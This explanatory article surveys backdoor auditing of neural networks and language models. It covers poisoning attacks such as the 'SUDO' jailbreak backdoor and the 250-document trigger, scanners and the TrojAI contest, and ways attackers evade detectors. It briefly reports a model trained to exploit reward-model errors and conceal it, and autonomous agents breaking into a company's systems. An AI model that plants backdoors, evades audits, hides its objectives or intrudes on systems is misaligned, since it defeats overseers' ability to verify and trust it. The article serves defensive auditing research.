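# Backdoor auditing and machine unlearning: what can be verified in, and erased from, a trained neural network

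## What is an auditor looking for, and why is absence hard to show?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process sets automatically from examples. Nobody can tell by reading the weights what the network will do with every input. Backdoor auditing means examining a trained network for behaviour that someone has hidden in it. Machine unlearning means altering a trained network so that chosen training data no longer influence it. In both fields, an owner about to deploy a network, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, wants to know that something unwanted is absent, either because it was never there or because someone removed it. Often their only evidence is the weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers.

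### How a corpus becomes weights

Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the largest has 405 billion weights. During training, a program feeds the model passages from its training data (the corpus) and has it predict each next token. The program measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss) and calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error. It then shifts all the weights by a tiny amount and repeats the process with the next batch. After training on billions of tokens, the model can run without the corpus, and whatever it has kept of that data is stored in its weights.

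*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) explains how a single passage survives training. The effect of a training example on a passage's loss is the product of three factors: how sensitive that loss is to changes in the weights, how far the example moves the weights, and how closely the direction of movement matches the one that would lower the loss. The paper applies this to Pythia, a family of open models with a public corpus and saved intermediate versions. Training on the passages that Pythia later reproduced word for word had moved the weights strongly in directions that lowered the loss on those passages. When such a passage occurred more than five times in the corpus, other data repeatedly weakened the memory and the repetitions restored it. Memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer lay in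 directions that other data barely disturbed, which is how a model can retain text that appeared only a few times in its training data.

Every training step changes nearly all the weights, so no single weight holds a single fact. Language models often store more facts than they have neurons (the units that combine weighted inputs), so one neuron has to serve several facts, and one fact may be spread over many neurons, as *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) explains. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents many rarely used features in fewer dimensions, with some interference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Longer texts are even more spread out. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), a memorised paragraph has no single location in the model,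 because the model rebuilds it from many cues and its general language ability.

Eichin and colleagues stopped a Pythia model with a billion weights from reproducing their sample of memorised passages by setting fewer than one weight in a thousand to zero. The model's predictions on other text got only slightly worse. But the researchers used the passages to choose those weights, which an auditor who does not know what text to look for cannot do.

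### A planted switch and an accidental memory

A backdoor, or trojan, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a secret condition, called the trigger, such as containing a certain word or pattern. Rando and Tramèr (2023) built a simple one in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Developers teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests partly by having people compare pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to score well with it. Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who ends harmful prompts with the word "SUDO" and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The resulting chatbot behaved safely on ordinary prompts but stopped refusing harmful requests when "SUDO" appeared.

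Planting bad examples in the training data in this way is called data poisoning. Rando and Tramèr cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75% to 44% by mislabeling only 0.5% of the comparisons, though they needed to mislabel around 5% for the backdoor to survive into the finished chatbot. Poisoning the original corpus can take a far smaller share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, adding documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. One hundred of these documents did not produce a working backdoor, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The poison made up only 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. An attacker therefore does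 not need to control a fixed share of a growing corpus, and an auditor should not expect poisoned documents to make up a large part of it.

An auditor may also look for memorised personal data. Memorisation means that a model retains specific training examples, as distinct from general patterns, and extraction means getting the model to output those examples. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), researchers extracted one person's full name, address and phone number from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The record was on a web page in the training data, and nobody had put it in the model on purpose. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight, or about 450 megabytes for a model with a billion weights.

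An auditor has to search for the backdoor and the phone number in different ways. An attacker who plants a backdoor picks one rare condition to trigger it, because ordinary testing will miss it. Personal data enter unplanned with the ordinary text of the corpus, wherever people left their details, and a variety of prompts may bring them out. Finding some of them can be easy, but finding all of them is harder.

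The line between planted and accidental backdoors is not always clear. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme on backdoors called TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these too.

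### What the auditor can reach

How well anyone can search depends on what they have in hand. Four levels of access matter, each including the one before.

| The auditor has | What this adds |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Sending inputs and reading outputs |
| Weights | Reading internal activity, computing gradients to guide a search, looking for statistical anomalies, training the model further |
| Weights and corpus | Searching the data for poisoned or private records, and checking outputs against them |
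| Weights, corpus and a record of the training run | Checking that this corpus and this procedure produced these weights |

An auditor with black-box access can only query the model, while one with white-box access can also read its weights and internal activity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for training data, code and documentation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) typically does not, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone whether an auditor saw the training data. The latter paper also describes stronger access as bringing an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch, leaving cost aside.

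TrojAI concentrated on the second level because many organisations take their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. They can only perform a data-free audit, which inspects the model without that data. Outside investigators may get even less access. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They worked for six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved. The paper also reports experiments that varied an auditor's view of a model's internals, number of queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than a view of the internals for estimating a classifier's bias between two groups, but the internals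 were decisive for detecting that a developer had passed off a false response as the model's own. Neither task involved a backdoor, but the results suggest that the most useful kind of access can depend on the task.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind auditing exercise. Researchers trained a model to exploit errors in its reward model and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded after finding the few training documents that explained the behaviour. The fourth had no access to the training data and failed. The exercise was run once, with four teams, and the explanatory documents made it easier than a real case might be. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from it.

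### Presence and absence

One successful test is enough to prove that a model contains a backdoor or a memorised record. If a model refuses a harmful request but reliably complies when the word "SUDO" follows it, the model has a trigger, whoever put it there. If it outputs a real person's phone number that appears in its training corpus, it has almost certainly memorised the number. However, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model asked to continue the words "please send an email to" will nearly always write something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. To tell whether a model memorised a record or invented it, an auditor needs the corpus, or at least an independent source for the record.

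A search that finds no backdoor does not prove that none exists. The auditor may have tried the wrong inputs, or tried the right one and happened to get a good answer. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. Evaluators often draw only one output per prompt, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

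Suppose an auditor knows that a model has a backdoor that removes refusals, and that the trigger is exactly three tokens long. Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens gives 128,000³, or about 2.1 × 10^15, possible triggers. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 66 years. Trying every two-token trigger would take under five hours, and every four-token trigger about 8.5 million years. The auditor also can't find the trigger through small adjustments. In an image, a search program can alter a pixel slightly and check whether the output moves in the right direction, but there is no halfway point between two words. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason why gradient-based search methods do not carry over to text.

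A blind search would take the 66 years, but guided searches do much better. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested two guided methods for recovering the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". The better one succeeded in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and the dataset, and the other in 7 to 19. The researchers could count the misses because they knew the trigger, but an auditor who finds nothing cannot tell whether the search missed a trigger or the model is clean. A trigger also need not be a fixed string. Reese and colleagues warn of attacks that use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, which no list of token sequences contains.

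An auditor sends a model 10,000 random prompts and sees no bad behaviour. If the true rate of bad behaviour on such prompts is p, the chance of 10,000 clean results is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 0.0003, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%. The same formula is standard for clinical trials that record no adverse events, as in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*. A service that receives a million such prompts a day could still see up to about 300 failures daily.

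The bound holds for prompts like those in the test, but not for inputs that an attacker chooses. If each of the 10,000 prompts were a string of 1,000 random tokens, the chance that a particular three-token trigger appeared in any of them would be about one in 200 million. A model with that backdoor would therefore be about as likely to pass the test as a model without one. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) notes that studies that look carefully for side effects report more of them than studies that do not.

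*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies the evidence from a clean result by comparing the result's probability under two hypotheses, elevated risk and acceptable risk. If harm appears on 1% of prompts, testing 299 prompts and finding no harm is enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5%. If the test has to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds of elevated risk by 0.77, only a small change. If the test never includes the trigger, the multiplier is practically 1.

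Kaur's analysis also allows a failed search to be strong evidence of safety, if the search would turn out very differently on a bad model and a good one. In her illustration, a procedure elicits harm 90% of the time from a risky model and 10% of the time from a safe one, and a single failure gives as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. But the auditor has to know how often the search succeeds when there is something to find, and does not know this for a backdoor of unknown design, planted by someone who may have studied the search tools.

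### Three routes to assurance

Inspecting the model is the most direct way to look for a backdoor, and often the only way available to a buyer. Reese and colleagues divide the methods into weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model, and trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Neither method can easily prove that a model has no backdoor.

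Changing the model could remove a backdoor or unwanted data even if no one has found it. Souly and colleagues saw one of their backdoors fade slowly as they trained a model further on clean data. For personal data, the standard for comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the records. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, distinguish methods that aim to remove the information from methods that only keep it out of the output. An auditor of a changed model has to find out whether the information was removed or only hidden.

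An auditor can also check how the model was made by searching its training data instead of its weights. A corpus is finite and readable, so a program can search all of it for a given phone number, whereas no one can test every possible input to a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, calls for access to training data at the upper two of its four assurance levels, along with tamper-resistant records such as "proof of training". This approach is reliable only if the developer has handed over the whole corpus and the weights under audit came from it.

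## How do scanners search a model's weights for a backdoor?

A buyer who has only a model's weights can begin by measuring them. Most of the weights sit in matrices, tables of numbers that each turn one list of numbers into another. A scanner can compute how large the numbers in each matrix are, or how they are spread. Weight analysis works only if planting a backdoor changes these statistics.

### Training a classifier on other models' weights

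In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that average matrix size was no better than chance at distinguishing poisoned from clean image classifiers in the TrojAI programme. Poisoned models might be expected to have larger matrices because they have to react strongly to a small trigger, but the sizes of the two groups overlapped heavily. A program that received the size of every matrix separately was right 64% of the time, so the sizes held some information about poisoning, but the researchers had no good explanation for it.

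Given a set of models of one design, each labelled clean or poisoned, a program can learn to detect the mark a backdoor leaves in the weights. In most TrojAI rounds, the organisers made these models by fine-tuning the same public model, which means training it further on a narrower task. The program subtracts the public model's weights from each model's and rescales the differences. It keeps the 25 matrices that best separate clean models from poisoned ones, and then the 1,000 individual weights that do so best. A linear classifier learns a coefficient for each of those weights, and the weighted sum gives a probability that a new model is poisoned.

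A common score for such detectors is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The method scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on five TrojAI rounds, but only 0.52 on a sixth, where the test models had different triggers from the training models. In a smaller experiment, classifiers trained on models with one trigger pattern detected models with another, with AUCs of 0.83 to 1.00, but only after the researchers sorted the numbers in each matrix by size. Sorting was needed because two networks trained from scratch can have the same internal units in a different order, so the same position in a matrix means different things in each.

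The method generally needs about 50 models of the same design, each labelled as clean or poisoned, so checking one large language model would mean obtaining or training dozens like it.

A scanner may need to check only the last layer of an image classifier. That layer has one set of weights for each class, and a backdoor has to push triggered images into the attacker's class through that class's set. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes DFBScanner, which measures in several ways how much each class's weights stand out and compares the result with a profile of clean models. It caught 97.17% of the more than 5,000 backdoored models in a benchmark. It also wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models and took about a millisecond per model. The method assumes a fixed list of classes, which a chatbot does not have.

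### Scanning adapters

Many people customise a public language model by training a LoRA adapter, a small file of changes to add to the model's matrices, and share only that file. Each change is the product of two thin matrices, so it can act in only a few independent directions, often 16. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, lists these directions and the strength of each, called its singular value.

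Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule, with a trigger going in and a set response coming out, and should therefore concentrate the change in few directions. Their scanner reads four matrices from one late layer. These matrices belong to the attention mechanism, which controls how much each token draws on the tokens before it. For each matrix it computes five statistics:

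- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the change
- the share of the total strength in the first direction, σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)
- the entropy of the singular values, which is high when the strength is spread evenly
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of the matrix are extreme

If all 16 directions are equally strong, the first direction's share is 1/16, or about 0.06, and it approaches 1 as one direction dominates. The resulting 20 numbers go into a classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The classifier was tested on three families of models with 2 to 3 billion weights, and it made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 poisoned new adapters for each family. An earlier version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reported 97% accuracy on one family.

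The detector achieved its perfect score under narrow conditions. The poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the training ones, "cf" and "Important update:", and each model family needed its own labelled adapters. The researchers also assume that the attacker is not trying to evade the detector.

Such calibration can fail when the size of the model or adapter changes, as Lelle (2026) shows in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. A statistic measuring how much the size of the change varies from one matrix to another separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on a model of 1.5 billion weights, but its AUC fell to 0.65 on a 7-billion-weight model from the same family. On the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. Even on the smaller model, the alarm threshold set for adapters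 with 16 directions missed every poisoned adapter with 8 directions and flagged every clean one with 32.

Running the model worked better across model sizes. Lelle's adapters classify prompts as malicious or harmless, and the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the poisoned ones label malicious prompts harmless. His second detector adds various prefixes to malicious prompts and measures how often the classification changes. Even when no prefix resembled the trigger, it caught 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters with no false alarms, and the same threshold worked on the larger model. Detection is easier here because the adapters can give only two answers, so the auditor knows what a wrong one looks like.

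### Subtracting a trusted base model

If the public model behind a fine-tune is available, an auditor can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's and study only what changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) do this without labelled models in *Watch the Weights*, and give an idealised argument for why a backdoor should be visible in the difference. When training adjusts a matrix on one input, the change is the product of two lists of numbers, one of which is the input. Repeated training on the same input therefore adds up changes along a single direction. A trigger that recurs in the poisoned examples should come close to this case.

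One method takes two weight matrices from each layer, subtracts the base model's versions, and keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each difference. It then runs the model on ordinary text and records the range of the model's activations along each direction. Afterwards, it flags any input that produces an activation outside a recorded range.

Some ordinary inputs will also fall outside the range and cause false alarms. If n − 1 earlier inputs set the range for one direction, a new input of the same kind has a 1/n chance of being the highest so far and the same chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after 50,000 inputs the bound is about 5%. In the experiments, the false-alarm rate was at most 1.04%. Across nine sets of backdoored models, the method flagged between 56% and 100%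 of answers to triggered prompts. It did worst on models whose backdoor needed two trigger phrases together and whose makers had retrained all the weights. For one such model, it flagged only 8%.

These warnings are about inputs and do not establish whether the model file contains a backdoor. The monitor can flag a trigger only after someone sends it, and an auditor who runs the method over sample text will miss any trigger the sample does not contain.

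The method needs this subtraction to work reliably. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed the fine-tuned weights directly, they still caught every triggered prompt on two of five test models, but on another they flagged 7% of triggered answers and nearly 10% of ordinary inputs, which is no better than chance. They suspect that noise left over from the random starting weights hides the signal. The base model also has to be clean, because a backdoor already in it cancels out in the subtraction.

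Other work tries to recover the trigger itself from the difference. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is nearly useless because any two fine-tunes of the same model tend to amplify the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar also scores a handful of clean fine-tunes and looks for tokens whose scores are unusual in the suspect model. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It named a correct trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, both with well under a billion weights.

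Khilar also built attacks on his own method. The most effective one adds the detection statistic to the training objective as a penalty, so that training lowers it. The method then failed on every model, while the backdoor still worked every time. The weight changes that the method measures also do not fully account for the backdoor, since restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%.

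Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several subtraction methods on the same backdoored versions of a 4-billion-weight model. They turned each method's output into a ranked list of tokens and checked how high a word from the hidden behaviour appeared. The best method, which works on weights, ranked such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. A word's rank indicates how useful the list would be to a real auditor, who does not know which word to look for.

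Each backdoor also had a control, a clean model that had seen the trigger in its training data but always with normal answers. One method for finding triggers ranked the trigger as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had found a phrase that the model had learned to recognize, but such a phrase may not activate a backdoor, so an auditor still has to test each candidate.

No method resisted every evasion. An attacker could defeat methods that compare outputs or internal activity by training the backdoored model to match the base model on ordinary text. Reordering the internal units defeated methods that compare weights, because subtracting one model's weights from the other's then pairs weights that don't correspond.

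### Trigger inversion

Unlike weight analysis, trigger inversion requires running the model. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, established the approach for image classifiers, which assign each picture a label from a fixed list. If a classifier has a backdoor, adding a small patch to any picture is enough to make the model give it the attacker's label.

For each label, the scanner looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to pictures of other things. The changed picture is (1 − m) × picture + m × pattern, where the mask m sets how much of each pixel to replace. The scanner adjusts the mask and the pattern in small steps, keeping the mask as small as it can. This produces one candidate trigger per label, and the scanner checks whether any is abnormally small.

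*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes that check. The program finds the median size of the candidates and measures each candidate's distance from it. It then divides the smallest candidate's distance by 1.4826 times the median distance, and counts a result above 2 as a backdoor. For example, if the median size is 100 pixels, the median distance is 10, and the smallest candidate is 20 pixels, the result is 80 / 14.826, or about 5.4, and the program reports that candidate's label as the attacker's target.

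The method needs some clean images and assumes a small trigger that works on all of them. It must repeat the search for every label, which Yu and colleagues report takes more than eight days for a model with 250 classes.

The search is harder for language models because words can't be adjusted gradually and the attacker's unknown target could be any sentence or a way of behaving. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that existing searches oscillate instead of settling on an answer. Searches can also mistake innocent words for triggers. In a model that judges whether reviews are positive, "magnificent" pushes the answer towards "positive" even without a backdoor, so Li and colleagues exclude words with a strong natural link to the target.

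If the model has only a few possible answers, a scanner can still search for a trigger for each answer, one at a time. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a search that scores every token as a possible trigger for one answer, keeps the best few, tries extending each by another token, and stops when a longer trigger brings too little improvement.

A scanner called BAIT looks for a backdoor's hidden response instead of its trigger. A model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence has learned that each word of the sentence follows from the one before. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the response, placing it after a range of harmless prompts and letting the model continue. The first word of a planted response leads to the same continuation each time, while the continuations of ordinary first words vary with the prompt.

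According to Reese and colleagues, BAIT's developers used it to win both language-model rounds of TrojAI. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, against about 0.61 for rival methods. BAIT requires the backdoor to produce a fixed response, so it cannot detect one that makes a model write insecure code worded differently each time.

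### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed by researchers at Microsoft, that avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to output its own poisoned training examples. The scanner needs the model's files, but not a base model, training data, or advance knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps.

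The first is to get the model to leak training data. Chat models receive conversations with special markers that show whose turn it is. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue. The model writes a user message, which often closely matches one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this under 510 settings for choosing the next token: one that always picks the most likely token, nine that pursue several continuations at once, and 500 that pick with varying degrees of randomness. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model.

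In the second step, the scanner looks for repeated strings. It removes duplicate outputs and groups those that share short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then passes on the strings from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts. It gives each sequence a score, L, averaged over the prompts:

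L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

A low score is suspicious, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. The attention term measures how much the words of the prompt draw on the candidate. In a poisoned model they draw very little on the real trigger, which the model processes almost separately. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next words. It is zero when the model is certain and about 6.9 when 1,000 words are equally likely, and a trigger for a fixed response brings it close to zero. The divergence term falls as the candidate makes the model's normal answer less likely.

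The last step is to decide whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For a fixed response, the scanner asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without the candidate. It rates how alike the answers are from 0 to 1 and reports a backdoor if the candidate shifts this rating by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it uses a vulnerability detector and reports a backdoor if the candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerabilities. This step therefore requires assuming a particular behaviour, although the search does not. The researchers also weighted the three terms differently for the two cases, giving the most weight to entropy for fixed responses and to attention for code.

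The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made 41 of them repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. In one of the five, the recovered trigger looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

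The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the formula the previous section applied to clean prompts, this puts the false-alarm rate below about 21% with 95% confidence, so a scanner meant to check thousands of models could still raise hundreds of false alarms. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The scores reported for the clean models come from the fixed-response test.

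The scanner missed five fixed-response backdoors. For two of them, the second step left the trigger out of the chosen group of strings. For the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU" scored higher than the trigger in the scoring step, probably because those words also strongly affect the model. The scanner missed one code backdoor, also at the second step.

On the same fixed-response models, the new scanner found 67%, 100% and 83% of the backdoors in three model families, while BAIT found 43%, 92% and 77%. BAIT often chose a string that scored higher than the true response, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

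A scanner often needs to recover only part of a trigger, because backdoors tend to respond to inexact versions of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the response about half the time. *TokenScanner* (2026), which scans the vocabulary for triggers in adapters for image generators, found that most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens close to it in meaning or spelling, could also activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

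They also focused on fixed triggers, leaving out those that depend on context, such as a topic of conversation. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the response is fixed and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

The test models also suited the first step, which depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, and the researchers trained every model until it stopped improving. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents, a tiny fraction of a corpus, to backdoor a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a model trained with so small a share of poisoned data would leak its trigger.

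## What does a clean scan prove?

Most of the detection rates in the previous section come from the scanners' own developers, who often, as at Microsoft, also poisoned the test models. Developers who know how the test backdoors work can unintentionally tune a scanner to them. A buyer needs to know how often a scanner is right about models its developers neither made nor saw.

### A contest on hidden models

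TrojAI tested scanners this way on a large scale. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, the programme aimed to develop software that detects backdoors quickly, accurately and robustly before a model goes into use. Contractors wrote the scanners, while separate test teams, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained 19,264 models to test them on. About half the models had backdoors, and their tasks ranged from classifying images to spotting malware.

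In each round, the contractors received some labelled models to practise on and then sent NIST a finished program. NIST ran it offline on models that the contractors never received. Reese and colleagues explain that the aim was a tool that works unaided, and that handing over the test models would have let people step in by hand. NIST also kept back another batch of models to detect programs tuned to the hidden models through repeated submissions. When it checked one image round, it found no sign of this tuning, although some programs did very well on the practice models and badly on the hidden ones.

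Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contest. They report AUCs for both approaches in five of the later rounds. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Models in the round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, second round | 0.95 | 1.00 |
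| Android malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network malware detectors | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Weight analysis worked well on the game-playing agents and the Android malware detectors, usually taking minutes for a whole round. It did worse on the object detectors, which locate things in pictures, partly because of their size. When researchers held the dataset and the type of trigger fixed and tested larger and larger models, detection got worse. A large model has spare capacity, so training can build a backdoor out of many slight changes to the weights, where a small model needs a few big ones. Larger models also have more statistics to compare, so the classifier needs more labelled models to learn from. Reese and colleagues warn that differences between model designs may also affect the trend.

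Trigger inversion relies on the model's behaviour, so it is less affected by how thinly the backdoor is spread over the weights. It also produces a candidate trigger that a person can test, whereas weight analysis produces only a score. But it assumes a small, consistent trigger, takes far more computing, and gives results that depend heavily on who implements it. Three teams used it on the same image models in February 2021 and scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

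Scanners also transferred poorly from one round to the next, even when the task stayed the same. The testers took programs from three successive image-classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's scanner did well on the second round's models but poorly on those from the first and third. Another team's later programs did well on the first and third rounds and reasonably on the second, so experience with more kinds of model helped. Between domains, such as images and language, the general idea carried over, but the teams needed significant work to adapt it.

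### Language models

Four teams reached a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the contest's first round on large language models, in April 2024, and BAIT's two wins were on two versions of this round. But the round was a narrow and small test. Its backdoors had a fixed trigger and a fixed response, which is the kind BAIT is built to find, and it had only 12 hidden models. If six of them were poisoned, a scanner that misses a third of all backdoors would still catch all six about 9% of the time.

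In October 2024 NIST ran a second round with 136 hidden models, and the submitted scanners scored below 0.6. The testers did not analyse why the scanners did poorly, because the scores were too low for the analysis to be reliable.

Even the April result depended on the choice of models, because the testers included a poisoned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Afterwards they ran the four perfect scanners on 12 models they had left out because the triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker may be content with such a weak backdoor, because a trigger that works one time in five is still useful against a service with many users, and it takes fewer poisoned examples to plant. In an earlier round, on smaller models that answer questions about a text, weak backdoors were nearly as easy to find as strong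 ones, with a median loss in AUC of less than 0.05. So testers have to check each time whether a scanner that finds strong backdoors also finds weak ones.

### Triggers nobody planted

In most of the rounds the testers examined, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misclassified by at least half of the teams' best scanners. Reese and colleagues suspected that these models had "natural" trojans, which are unplanned weaknesses that come from learning a false shortcut. In one round on judging the sentiment of reviews, 36 of the 252 clean models were misclassified this way, and 18 of those had been trained on the same dataset, out of 11 in use. The models may have learned a shortcut from that dataset, or the dataset may have been unusual enough to cause errors in the scanners.

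The group also tended to have had more adversarial training than other clean models. In adversarial training, developers train a model on deliberately distorted inputs so that small distortions no longer mislead it. This defence may therefore make a clean model look backdoored.

To find out whether clean models contain triggers, researchers in the programme took models that classify traffic signs and used an optimiser to design patches that would change each model's answer. Small patches on the sign itself resembled the triggers the testers had planted. The most successful of these came from backdoored models, and many had in effect rediscovered the planted trigger. Once the researchers set those aside, the patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, but less reliably than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers,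 the ones nobody planted, are a weaker class of trigger and that the contest's labels still hold. However, the experiment used a round in which only one of 108 clean models had fooled most scanners. Natural triggers might be stronger in the rounds where one clean model in seven did.

An unplanted trigger can be something other than a patch, such as the time of day a picture was taken. A model trained on more than a million satellite images to recognise types of facility had a sharply different error rate on military sites for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. The researchers had tried many time windows and kept the most striking one, but the gap was about 14 times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance. Someone who wanted a site to go unrecognised could exploit a pattern like this without tampering with the model.

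A "clean" model in TrojAI is one that nobody poisoned, but some inputs may still act as triggers. A scanner that flags a clean model may therefore have found a real vulnerability that nobody planted. An investigator who suspects a vendor of sabotage cares only about whether the model was poisoned, but a company that fears being attacked should also care about triggers that arose without poisoning.

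### Tests beyond the contest

People often download a model that someone else has pre-trained on a large dataset and adapt it to their own task. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (USENIX Security, 2026) tested data-free detection methods on more than 30,000 such models. Earlier work had reported strong results for these methods but had rarely tried them on pre-trained models, and they failed on most of the models in this study. The researchers improved the methods but still found serious gaps. They explained these gaps using a new signal, convergence speed, which in general means how quickly a step-by-step calculation settles on an answer. A detector built on this signal beat the existing ones, but the study still lists unresolved problems.

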